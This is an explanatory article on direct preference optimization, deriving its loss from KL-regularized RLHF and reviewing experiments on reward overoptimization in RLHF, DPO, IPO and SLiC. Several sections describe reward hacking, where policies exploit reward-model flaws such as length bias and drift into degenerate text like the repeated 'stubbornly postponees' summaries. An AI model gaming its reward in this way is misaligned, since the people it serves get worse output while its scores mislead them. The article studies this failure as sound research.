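# Direct preference optimization: its derivation from KL-regularized RLHF and its overoptimization

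## Learning from preferences, the KL penalty and overoptimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on human judgments of which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI had used to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. DPO needs no separate model of human preferences and no reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, describes using DPO to improve qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, after supervised fine-tuning and a round of reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers.

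The derivation of DPO starts from the RLHF objective, which balances a learned reward against how far the model moves from its starting point. RLHF has a well-documented failure in which, past a certain point, more training against the learned reward makes the responses worse while their scores keep rising.

### The three stages of RLHF

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning terms, the model viewed as a distribution over responses is a *policy*.

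In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described what became the standard pipeline. It begins with supervised fine-tuning. Hired labelers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had pointed out a limit of this kind of training in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper on summarizing Reddit posts. The training loss does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym.

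The next stage therefore collects comparisons. For about 33,000 prompts, the InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The researchers then trained a *reward model*, a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, $r(x, y)$. Fitting that number to the labelers' choices requires some assumption about how rewards relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

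$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response (the "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one. Equal rewards give a preference of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimizing the negative log-likelihood over the dataset $D$ of comparisons:

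$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

A pair that the reward model orders correctly with a gap of 1 adds 0.31 to this loss before averaging, and a pair that it orders wrongly by the same gap adds 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a given prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

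The resulting reward model is imprecise. InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on labelers whose judgments weren't used in training, the models predicted just under 70% of their choices. Some of the errors are also systematic. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them. When the edits made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 63% of the time. The model was biased toward longer summaries, and optimization can exploit this kind of flaw.

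In the last stage, the policy trains against the reward model. InstructGPT used a further set of about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy generates a response to each prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Reinforcement learning is used because text consists of discrete tokens, so gradients cannot pass from the score back through the sampled words to the policy's weights.

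### The objective and its penalty

In practice RLHF does not maximize the score alone. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

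One estimates the KL divergence by sampling responses from the trained policy, computing how many times more probable each is under that policy than under the reference, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two responses. A policy that gives them 90% and 10% has a KL divergence of 0.37 nats from the reference, and one that always produces the same response has a divergence of 0.69 nats. If a policy always produces a response to which the reference gives a probability of one in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so it increases much more when the policy produces something the reference almost never would than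 when it drops something the reference would have produced.

The full objective is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

with the divergence averaged over prompts. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of a nat in units of reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that moves 10 nats from the reference has to gain at least one unit of reward to break even, and one unit is the gap that corresponds to a 73% preference. Implementations usually spread the penalty over the response. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, each token carries a charge of $\beta$ times the difference between its log-probabilities under the two policies, while the reward model's score arrives only at the end.

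Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty, and a rearrangement makes both visible:

$$-\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The term $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, which is large when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. It protects diversity by penalizing collapse onto a single response. Expected reward alone is a weighted average of scores, which is maximized by putting all the weight on the top-scoring response. A policy that did this perfectly would answer each prompt with one fixed response (barring ties), even if that response scored only slightly higher than the next.

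The remaining term favors responses to which the reference policy assigns high probability. This is justified because the reward model was trained largely on comparisons of responses from the supervised model or models close to it, so its scores are meaningful for similar responses. Its scores for text unlike anything in the comparisons are unchecked extrapolations, and the penalty keeps the policy away from such text.

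### What happens when training goes too far

*Overoptimization* is a decline in true quality as training further optimizes an imperfect measure of it. Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated this by training summarization policies with different KL coefficients against an early version of their reward model, then asking labelers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with further optimization labelers liked them less and less, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

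The summaries at the far end of that series are strange. One Reddit user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The overoptimized policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of unrelated posts, about a work computer and a broken fridge, contain the same misspelled "stubbornly postponees", and several end with a plea for "halp". The summaries keep the gist of each post, but the policy has learned a style that scores well and applies it to everything, so both of the things the penalty is meant to prevent have happened.

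Human judgments are too expensive for mapping this effect in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then trained a policy against a proxy. The policy had no access to the gold scores, but the researchers could measure its gold score at any point at almost no expense.

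The proxy score rose as the policy moved away from its starting point. The gold score rose more slowly, then leveled off and fell. This happened with both PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same point, so the same KL divergence can reflect different amounts of optimization under different methods. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and a milder decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. A larger policy did not overoptimize more, as the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion.

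Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses that leave the range of the proxy's training data. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, so the proxy rewards length without limit, including lengths at which more text no longer helps. Random error in the proxy would not be enough to make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for quality and for noise, so the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score but keeps rising.

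As they acknowledge, their experiment uses a gold model in place of a person, so it cannot capture any gap between what labelers choose and what they want. The proxies may also err differently from reward models trained on human choices, since each proxy is a neural network learning to copy another. The rise and fall itself seems reliable, because Stiennon and colleagues had already seen it with human judges. I would put less weight on the exact location of the peak.

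### What the penalty does to the curve

In most of these experiments, Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero and let the divergence grow. In one set they varied the penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the coefficient. A larger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping the training early would. It also raised the *proxy* score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

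On this evidence, the penalty affects how far a policy moves along the curve but doesn't change the curve itself. A well-chosen $\beta$ stops training near the peak, and a smaller one lets it continue past. The objective doesn't identify the right value, because locating the peak requires measuring true quality. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that maximizing a faulty reward within a smaller distance of the reference policy is still maximizing a faulty reward. It also notes that some recent large training runs for reasoning drop the penalty. One of its examples uses rule-based rewards, so there is no learned reward model that could become inaccurate as the policy changes.

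The finding may not be general. Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to their training settings, and PPO already implicitly limits how far each update moves the policy. Later work also suggests that the choice of reference matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared a fixed KL coefficient with one that shrinks during training, and with periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one. The shrinking coefficient beat the fixed one, and resetting the reference beat both. According to the paper, each reset keeps the policy close to a region where the reward model has so far been accurate, which a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model cannot do.

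### The question DPO raised

DPO replaces both the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single round of training on the preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by using the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective to turn the Bradley-Terry loss into a loss on the policy itself. Its appeal was partly practical, since reinforcement learning for the larger summarization model of Stiennon and colleagues had taken about 320 GPU-days. Liu, Fang and colleagues, in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), also list reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the reward, among the problems that led researchers to look for methods without a reward model.

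Removing the reward model may not remove this problem. A policy in DPO training does not generate responses and collect scores for them, so it cannot discover a scorer's blind spots by trial. But it learns from the same limited and noisy comparisons that made the reward model unreliable. Rafailov and colleagues left the question open. In their dialogue experiment, the win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge, here GPT-4, preferred the model's response to a baseline response) fell slightly late in training, and they asked whether this was another form of overoptimization.

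## How the DPO loss follows from the KL-regularized optimum, and what beta does

The RLHF objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the policy with the best balance of reward and KL divergence is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x, y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, \exp(r(x, y')/\beta)$$

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. If one response earns one more unit of reward than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is higher than under the reference policy by a factor of about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

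### Why this policy is the optimum

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove the result by rewriting the objective as a KL divergence. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ doesn't change which policy maximizes it, and both of its terms are averages over the policy's responses, so they combine into one:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x, y)/\beta)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

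By the definition of $\pi^*$, the numerator on the right equals $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y \mid x)$. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for every response, it comes out of the average, which leaves

$$\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on the policy. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer of the objective.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Under the reference policy, A is the most likely response and C the least likely.

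| | A | B | C | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a KL penalty of 0.32, so its objective is 1.03. The reference policy's objective is 0.70. A policy that always produces C gets the full reward of 2, but its KL penalty is 1.61, so its objective is only 0.39. Halving $\beta$ nearly triples the optimal policy's KL divergence.

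Rafailov and colleagues credit this formula to earlier work. It is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{470}$ possible responses of exactly 100 tokens. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by sampling responses and adjusting the policy. In terms of the rewritten objective, this amounts to reducing the policy's KL divergence from $\pi^*$ without computing $\pi^*$.

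### From the optimum to the loss

The new step in DPO was to use the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward is now a function of the optimal policy, though the intractable $Z(x)$ is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only reward differences, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Let $\rho_\pi(x, y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the log-ratio of a policy $\pi$ to the reference. The predicted preference is then

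$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_{\pi^*}(x, y_w) - \rho_{\pi^*}(x, y_l)\big]\Big)$$

The three-response example confirms this. At $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio of policy to reference is 0.97 for C and −1.03 for A, and the difference is the original reward gap of 2. At $\beta = 0.5$, the log-ratios are 1.39 and −2.61. They differ by 4, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 2 again. The two policies are quite different, but both imply that people choose C over A 88% of the time.

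What remains is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and to look for the weights $\theta$ that make the recorded choices most probable. That is the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\rho_{\pi_\theta}(x, y_w) - \rho_{\pi_\theta}(x, y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with the separate network's score replaced by the *implicit reward*, $\hat r_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Fitting this reward to the preferences also fits the policy, because the policy is by construction the KL-regularized optimum for that reward.

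Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference. The reference never changes, so its two can be computed in advance. Ideally, the responses in the dataset come from the reference policy. When Rafailov and colleagues used a public dataset whose source model they didn't have, they first fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses and used it as the reference to reduce the mismatch with the source model.

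Azar and colleagues prove that DPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF with the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward, even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their proof assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses and that a best-fitting reward exists. No such reward exists if the loss keeps falling as some rewards go to infinity, which is often the case with real preference data.

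### The gradient

Differentiating the loss shows what training does to each pair:

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x, y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x, y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A gradient step pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The first factor weights this push by the probability of the wrong choice under the current implicit rewards. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair's weight falls to 0.12 if the implicit rewards come to order it correctly with a gap of 2, and rises to 0.88 if they order it wrongly by the same amount. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues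 found that a version of the method without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

### Which rewards the policy can represent

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, writing the reward as a log-ratio of probabilities does not restrict which rewards DPO can learn. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward function produces an equivalent one that is exactly $\beta$ times a log-ratio. In the example at $\beta = 1$, this turns the rewards 0, 1 and 2 into −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. DPO thus selects the member of each equivalent family for which $Z(x) = 1$.

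The theorem covers every reward function, but some patterns of preferences don't fit any reward function under the Bradley-Terry model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out which patterns are excluded. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, each rate implies a reward gap of 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2, and people must choose A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, their ordering is still consistent, but no rewards fit those rates, however large the model. RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model has the same limitation. The theorem also assumes the policy can take any form, which a real network with a fixed number of weights cannot.

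### What beta controls

In the derivation, $\beta$ is the coefficient on the KL divergence. If DPO exactly minimizes its loss under the conditions above, it produces the policy that RLHF with the same $\beta$ would ideally produce, with the same divergence from the reference.

The loss doesn't measure that divergence, because it uses only the probabilities of responses already in the dataset, not responses sampled from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues therefore measured it separately in an experiment that trained GPT-2-large to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They sampled from their policies every 100 training steps. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. In this small setting, at least, minimizing the DPO loss optimized the KL-regularized objective well.

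Within the loss, $\beta$ sets the scale of a *margin*, the difference between the two log-ratios:

$$m = \rho_{\pi_\theta}(x, y_w) - \rho_{\pi_\theta}(x, y_l)$$

Suppose a share $p$ of labelers prefer $y_w$. Their labels push the margin up, and the labels of the rest push it down. The loss is lowest where the pushes balance, which, by a standard result that Wills and colleagues restate for DPO, is where the predicted log-odds equal the true log-odds. The predicted log-odds are $\beta m$, so the target is

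$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

For $p = 0.9$ the log-odds are 2.2. At $\beta = 1$, the target margin is therefore 2.2, which means the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is nine times what it was under the reference. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target is about 22, or a factor of 3.5 billion. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and a margin of 22 spread over 100 tokens is 0.22 nats per token.

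The same margin can correspond to different KL divergences from the reference policy. The policy can reach it by making the preferred response much more probable or the rejected one much less probable. When the reference rarely produces either response, the first change can increase the divergence far more than the second. Both responses can even become less probable while the ratio of preferred to rejected rises.

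### Unanimous labels and IPO

As $p$ approaches 1, the target margin goes to infinity, which is the basis of Azar and colleagues' main criticism of DPO. If everyone prefers one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model fits the data best with an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability. This holds for every $\beta$, because an infinite gap divided by any $\beta$ is still infinite. The KL penalty restrains the solution less as preferences get closer to unanimous.

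Small samples of preference labels are often unanimous even though the underlying preferences rarely are. If 80% of people prefer one response, three independent labels will all favor it about half the time. With a single label per pair, the observed share favoring the chosen response is always 100%, so the loss on that pair alone has no finite minimum.

RLHF has the same problem in principle, since its reward model trains on the same labels. Azar and colleagues argue that it fares better in practice because researchers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to regularize.

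The argument concerns the minimum of the loss, but real training stops before reaching it. The weight on a pair with one label falls to 0.1 at a margin of 2.2 if $\beta = 1$, but only at a margin of 22 if $\beta = 0.1$. So $\beta$ still affects how far the policy has moved when training ends, as do the number of steps and the learning rate. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a partial remedy. A network also shares its weights across pairs, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can keep a margin small even when each pair has only one label.

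Their own solution, identity preference optimization (IPO), changes what the policy maximizes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF in effect maximizes the log-odds of being preferred, which have no upper limit. IPO maximizes the probability of being preferred to a response drawn from the data distribution, which cannot exceed 1, minus the same KL penalty. The optimum has the same form as before, with this probability in place of the reward, and its margins are always finite. The resulting loss on preference pairs is a squared error:

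$$L_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\left[\left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

Azar and colleagues write $\tau$ for $\beta$. The 2 in $1/(2\beta)$ comes from counting each pair twice, once in each order. One order has a target of $1/\beta$ and the other a target of 0, and the best compromise is halfway between them. Other papers scale the loss so that the target is $1/\beta$, so the same $\beta$ can mean a margin twice as large.

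When a pair's labels disagree, the squared loss for that pair alone is lowest at $(p - \tfrac{1}{2})/\beta$.

| Share preferring $y_w$ | DPO, $\beta = 1$ | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | IPO, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 1.1 | 11 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 5.0 |

With two responses, a reference that splits evenly between them and unanimous labels, DPO's optimal policy gives the preferred response a probability of 1 for any $\beta$. IPO's gives it 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$. If the margin passes IPO's target, the gradient reverses and reduces it. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) is in between. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a version whose loss on a pair is $\max(0,\, 1 - \beta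 m)$. This loss stops increasing the margin $m$ once it reaches $1/\beta$ but does not reduce a larger margin. A finite target on the training pairs is still a weaker guarantee than a limit on KL divergence, and IPO can overoptimize too.

### A claimed hidden assumption

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, make a different objection. They claim that the derivation of DPO hides an assumption about the reference policy. According to their main theorem, DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if every pair in the data satisfies

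$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\,\frac{r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)}{\beta}$$

This is the condition for RLHF's optimal policy to make the preferred response more probable than the rejected one. It fails when the reference policy favors the rejected response too strongly for the reward to overcome. In that case, they argue, RLHF's optimal policy still favors the rejected response, while DPO keeps moving the policy toward the preferred one.

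The derivation requires only that differences in reward equal $\beta$ times differences in log-ratios. This is true whichever response ends up more probable, so the algebra doesn't support the claim. In the three-response example, raising $\beta$ to 3 gives an optimal policy of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30. The worst response, A, is still the most probable, so the pair of C and A violates the condition. But the log-ratios are 0.398 for C and −0.269 for A, and three times their difference is still 2. If people choose C over A 88% of the time, as those rewards imply, the DPO loss on that pair is lowest at exactly this margin.

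Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution is valid regardless of the condition. Their argument depends on a proof that the two methods have different optima when the condition fails. The proof starts from RLHF's optimal policy, makes the preferred response relatively more probable in a pair that violates the condition, and shows that the DPO loss falls. But it includes only labels that favor $y_w$, and under the Bradley-Terry model some labels favor the other response. For C and A, 88% of labels favor C. Widening the gap in implicit reward from 2 to 3 reduces the loss on those labels from 0.13 to 0.05 but raises it on the other 12% from 2.13 to 3.05, so the average loss rises from 0.37 to 0.41.

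The proof also never uses the violated condition, so the same steps would separate DPO from RLHF even under a good reference policy. The steps show the problem that Azar and colleagues had already identified with unanimous labels. Later in the same appendix, Yang and colleagues give identical formulas for the optima of DPO and RLHF.

DPO can reach a low loss while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Wills and colleagues also observe that DPO learns to order responses by how much their probability has changed relative to the reference, not by the probability itself. But RLHF's optimum has this property too, as Yang and colleagues concede, so it doesn't distinguish the two methods.

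Violating the condition also does not necessarily mean that the reference is bad. Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$. In their data, the reward contributes only 0.20 to the log-probability difference on average, while the reference's differences have a standard deviation of about 47. The violation rate is therefore close to the share of pairs in which the reference gives the rejected response a higher probability. That can happen whenever the preferred response is longer, since longer responses generally have lower total probability.

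Their method adds an extra margin to the DPO loss, which did help when they deliberately made the reference worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the data. With that reference, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of conversational ability, compared with 27.6% for their method. But the extra margin moves the optimum away from that of the original RLHF objective, so the improvement is evidence for using a different objective when the reference is poor, not evidence that DPO fails to optimize the original one.

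## Experiments that measure overoptimization in DPO and related methods

The first experiments with DPO showed little sign of overoptimization. DPO outperformed PPO in the sentiment test, where Rafailov and colleagues did 22 training runs across several methods, varying $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and the KL target from 3 to 12 for PPO. They also trained GPT-J, an open language model, to summarize Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of these comparisons, and PPO's won 57% at its best sampling temperature. On news articles, which neither policy was trained on, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

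These win rates could not have revealed a decline at large KL divergences, because Rafailov and colleagues hardly tuned $\beta$ for summarization and did not plot the win rates against KL divergence. The only hint of overoptimization was a slight decline late in the dialogue experiment, which had led them to raise the question. DPO trains no separate reward model, but the policy might still exploit errors in its implicit reward.

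### Win rates that rise and then fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured overoptimization in DPO, IPO and SLiC. They used about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries to train three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size with each method at seven values of $\beta$, for a total of 63 combinations. Each run made one pass through the data, and the researchers saved checkpoints along the way. To evaluate a checkpoint, they had it summarize 256 held-out posts and asked GPT-4 to compare each summary with the one in the dataset.

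With all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. Runs with a small $\beta$, and so a large KL budget, reached their highest win rates after only about 25% of the data, then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing. At the batch size used, 25% of the data is about 180 gradient steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The decline therefore began soon after warmup ended, and its timing probably depends on the learning rate as well as on $\beta$.

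The 1B model fared worst. At the same $\beta$ it moved much further from the reference than the larger models did, and it began to overoptimize almost immediately. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not change where the gold score peaked, but they kept the reward model fixed. In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model, and larger reward models made the decline milder in their experiments.

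DPO and SLiC behaved alike, while IPO overoptimized less and showed little or no decline at 6.9B parameters. IPO also ended at a lower KL divergence for the same $\beta$, as expected from a loss with a finite target margin. Some of its advantage may therefore come from staying closer to the reference policy.

### The fitted curve

Gao and colleagues had summarized their reinforcement learning results with a formula relating reward to KL divergence. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fitted the same formula to DPO, IPO and SLiC, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward:

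$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the data. The original paper calls them alpha and beta, but this beta is unrelated to the coefficient on the KL penalty. The formula describes the change in quality from the starting point, so it gives zero at $d = 0$. Early on, the first term dominates and quality rises roughly in proportion to $d$. The logarithm then slows the rise until the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. If the peak is at a KL divergence of 25 nats, for instance, then $d = 5$ there, and the curve returns to its starting value at $d = 13.6$, or 185 nats.

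This formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so most of the improvement comes from the square root rather than the logarithm. The choice of formula matters mainly for extrapolation. Gains fall to zero at twice the KL divergence of the peak if the curve is quadratic in KL divergence, at four times if it is quadratic in $d$, and at about 7.4 times if it is logarithmic. The fit supports a rise and fall, but it is weak evidence of how bad a policy becomes far past the peak.

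### Length, training loss and likelihood

One possible cause of the decline is response length. Preference datasets often favor longer responses, and Park and colleagues had found that DPO keeps making responses longer after they stop improving. They proposed a version of DPO that corrects for length, which Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tried on the 2.8B model. The correction improved length-adjusted win rates and changed the shape of the curve, but the win rate still fell at large KL divergences. In part of the range, the corrected model did worse than the standard one.

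They also measured how well the length of a response predicts its implicit reward, by fitting a straight line to each model's own responses. Length explained more of the variation in implicit reward for the 1B model than for the larger ones, and more at small KL budgets than at large ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest feature that separates good responses from bad. Length is also unlikely to be the main cause of the decline, because the decline occurs at large budgets, where length explains less.

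Ordinary training statistics were of little help in finding the peak. One such statistic is the implicit reward's accuracy as a classifier, which is how often it is higher for the preferred response. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had almost no relationship with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models were better at both, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The DPO loss did not predict the win rate any better, so the checkpoint with the lowest loss may be well past the peak.

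The probability of the preferred responses is more informative, though not in the obvious way. It usually *falls* during DPO training, which sounds like a malfunction. But the reference policy has typically been fine-tuned on responses like the preferred ones, so that

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\rho_{\pi_\theta}(x, y_w)\big] \approx \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

Here $\rho_{\pi_\theta}$ is again the log-ratio of the policy to the reference. The right-hand side is the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. It grows as the policy moves away from the reference in any direction, so we should expect these probabilities to fall somewhat. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues plotted win rates against the square root of this quantity, they found the same hump-shaped curve. The probability of preferred responses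 fell both while the policy was improving and while it was getting worse.

### Is this the same failure as in RLHF?

This study gives good evidence for the hump, but the smooth fitted curves make it look more precise than it is. The researchers ran each configuration once and gave no error bars. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small difference between two checkpoints may be noise. The stronger evidence is that the hump recurs across losses and model sizes. The researchers also found it with Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on a dataset of dialogues.

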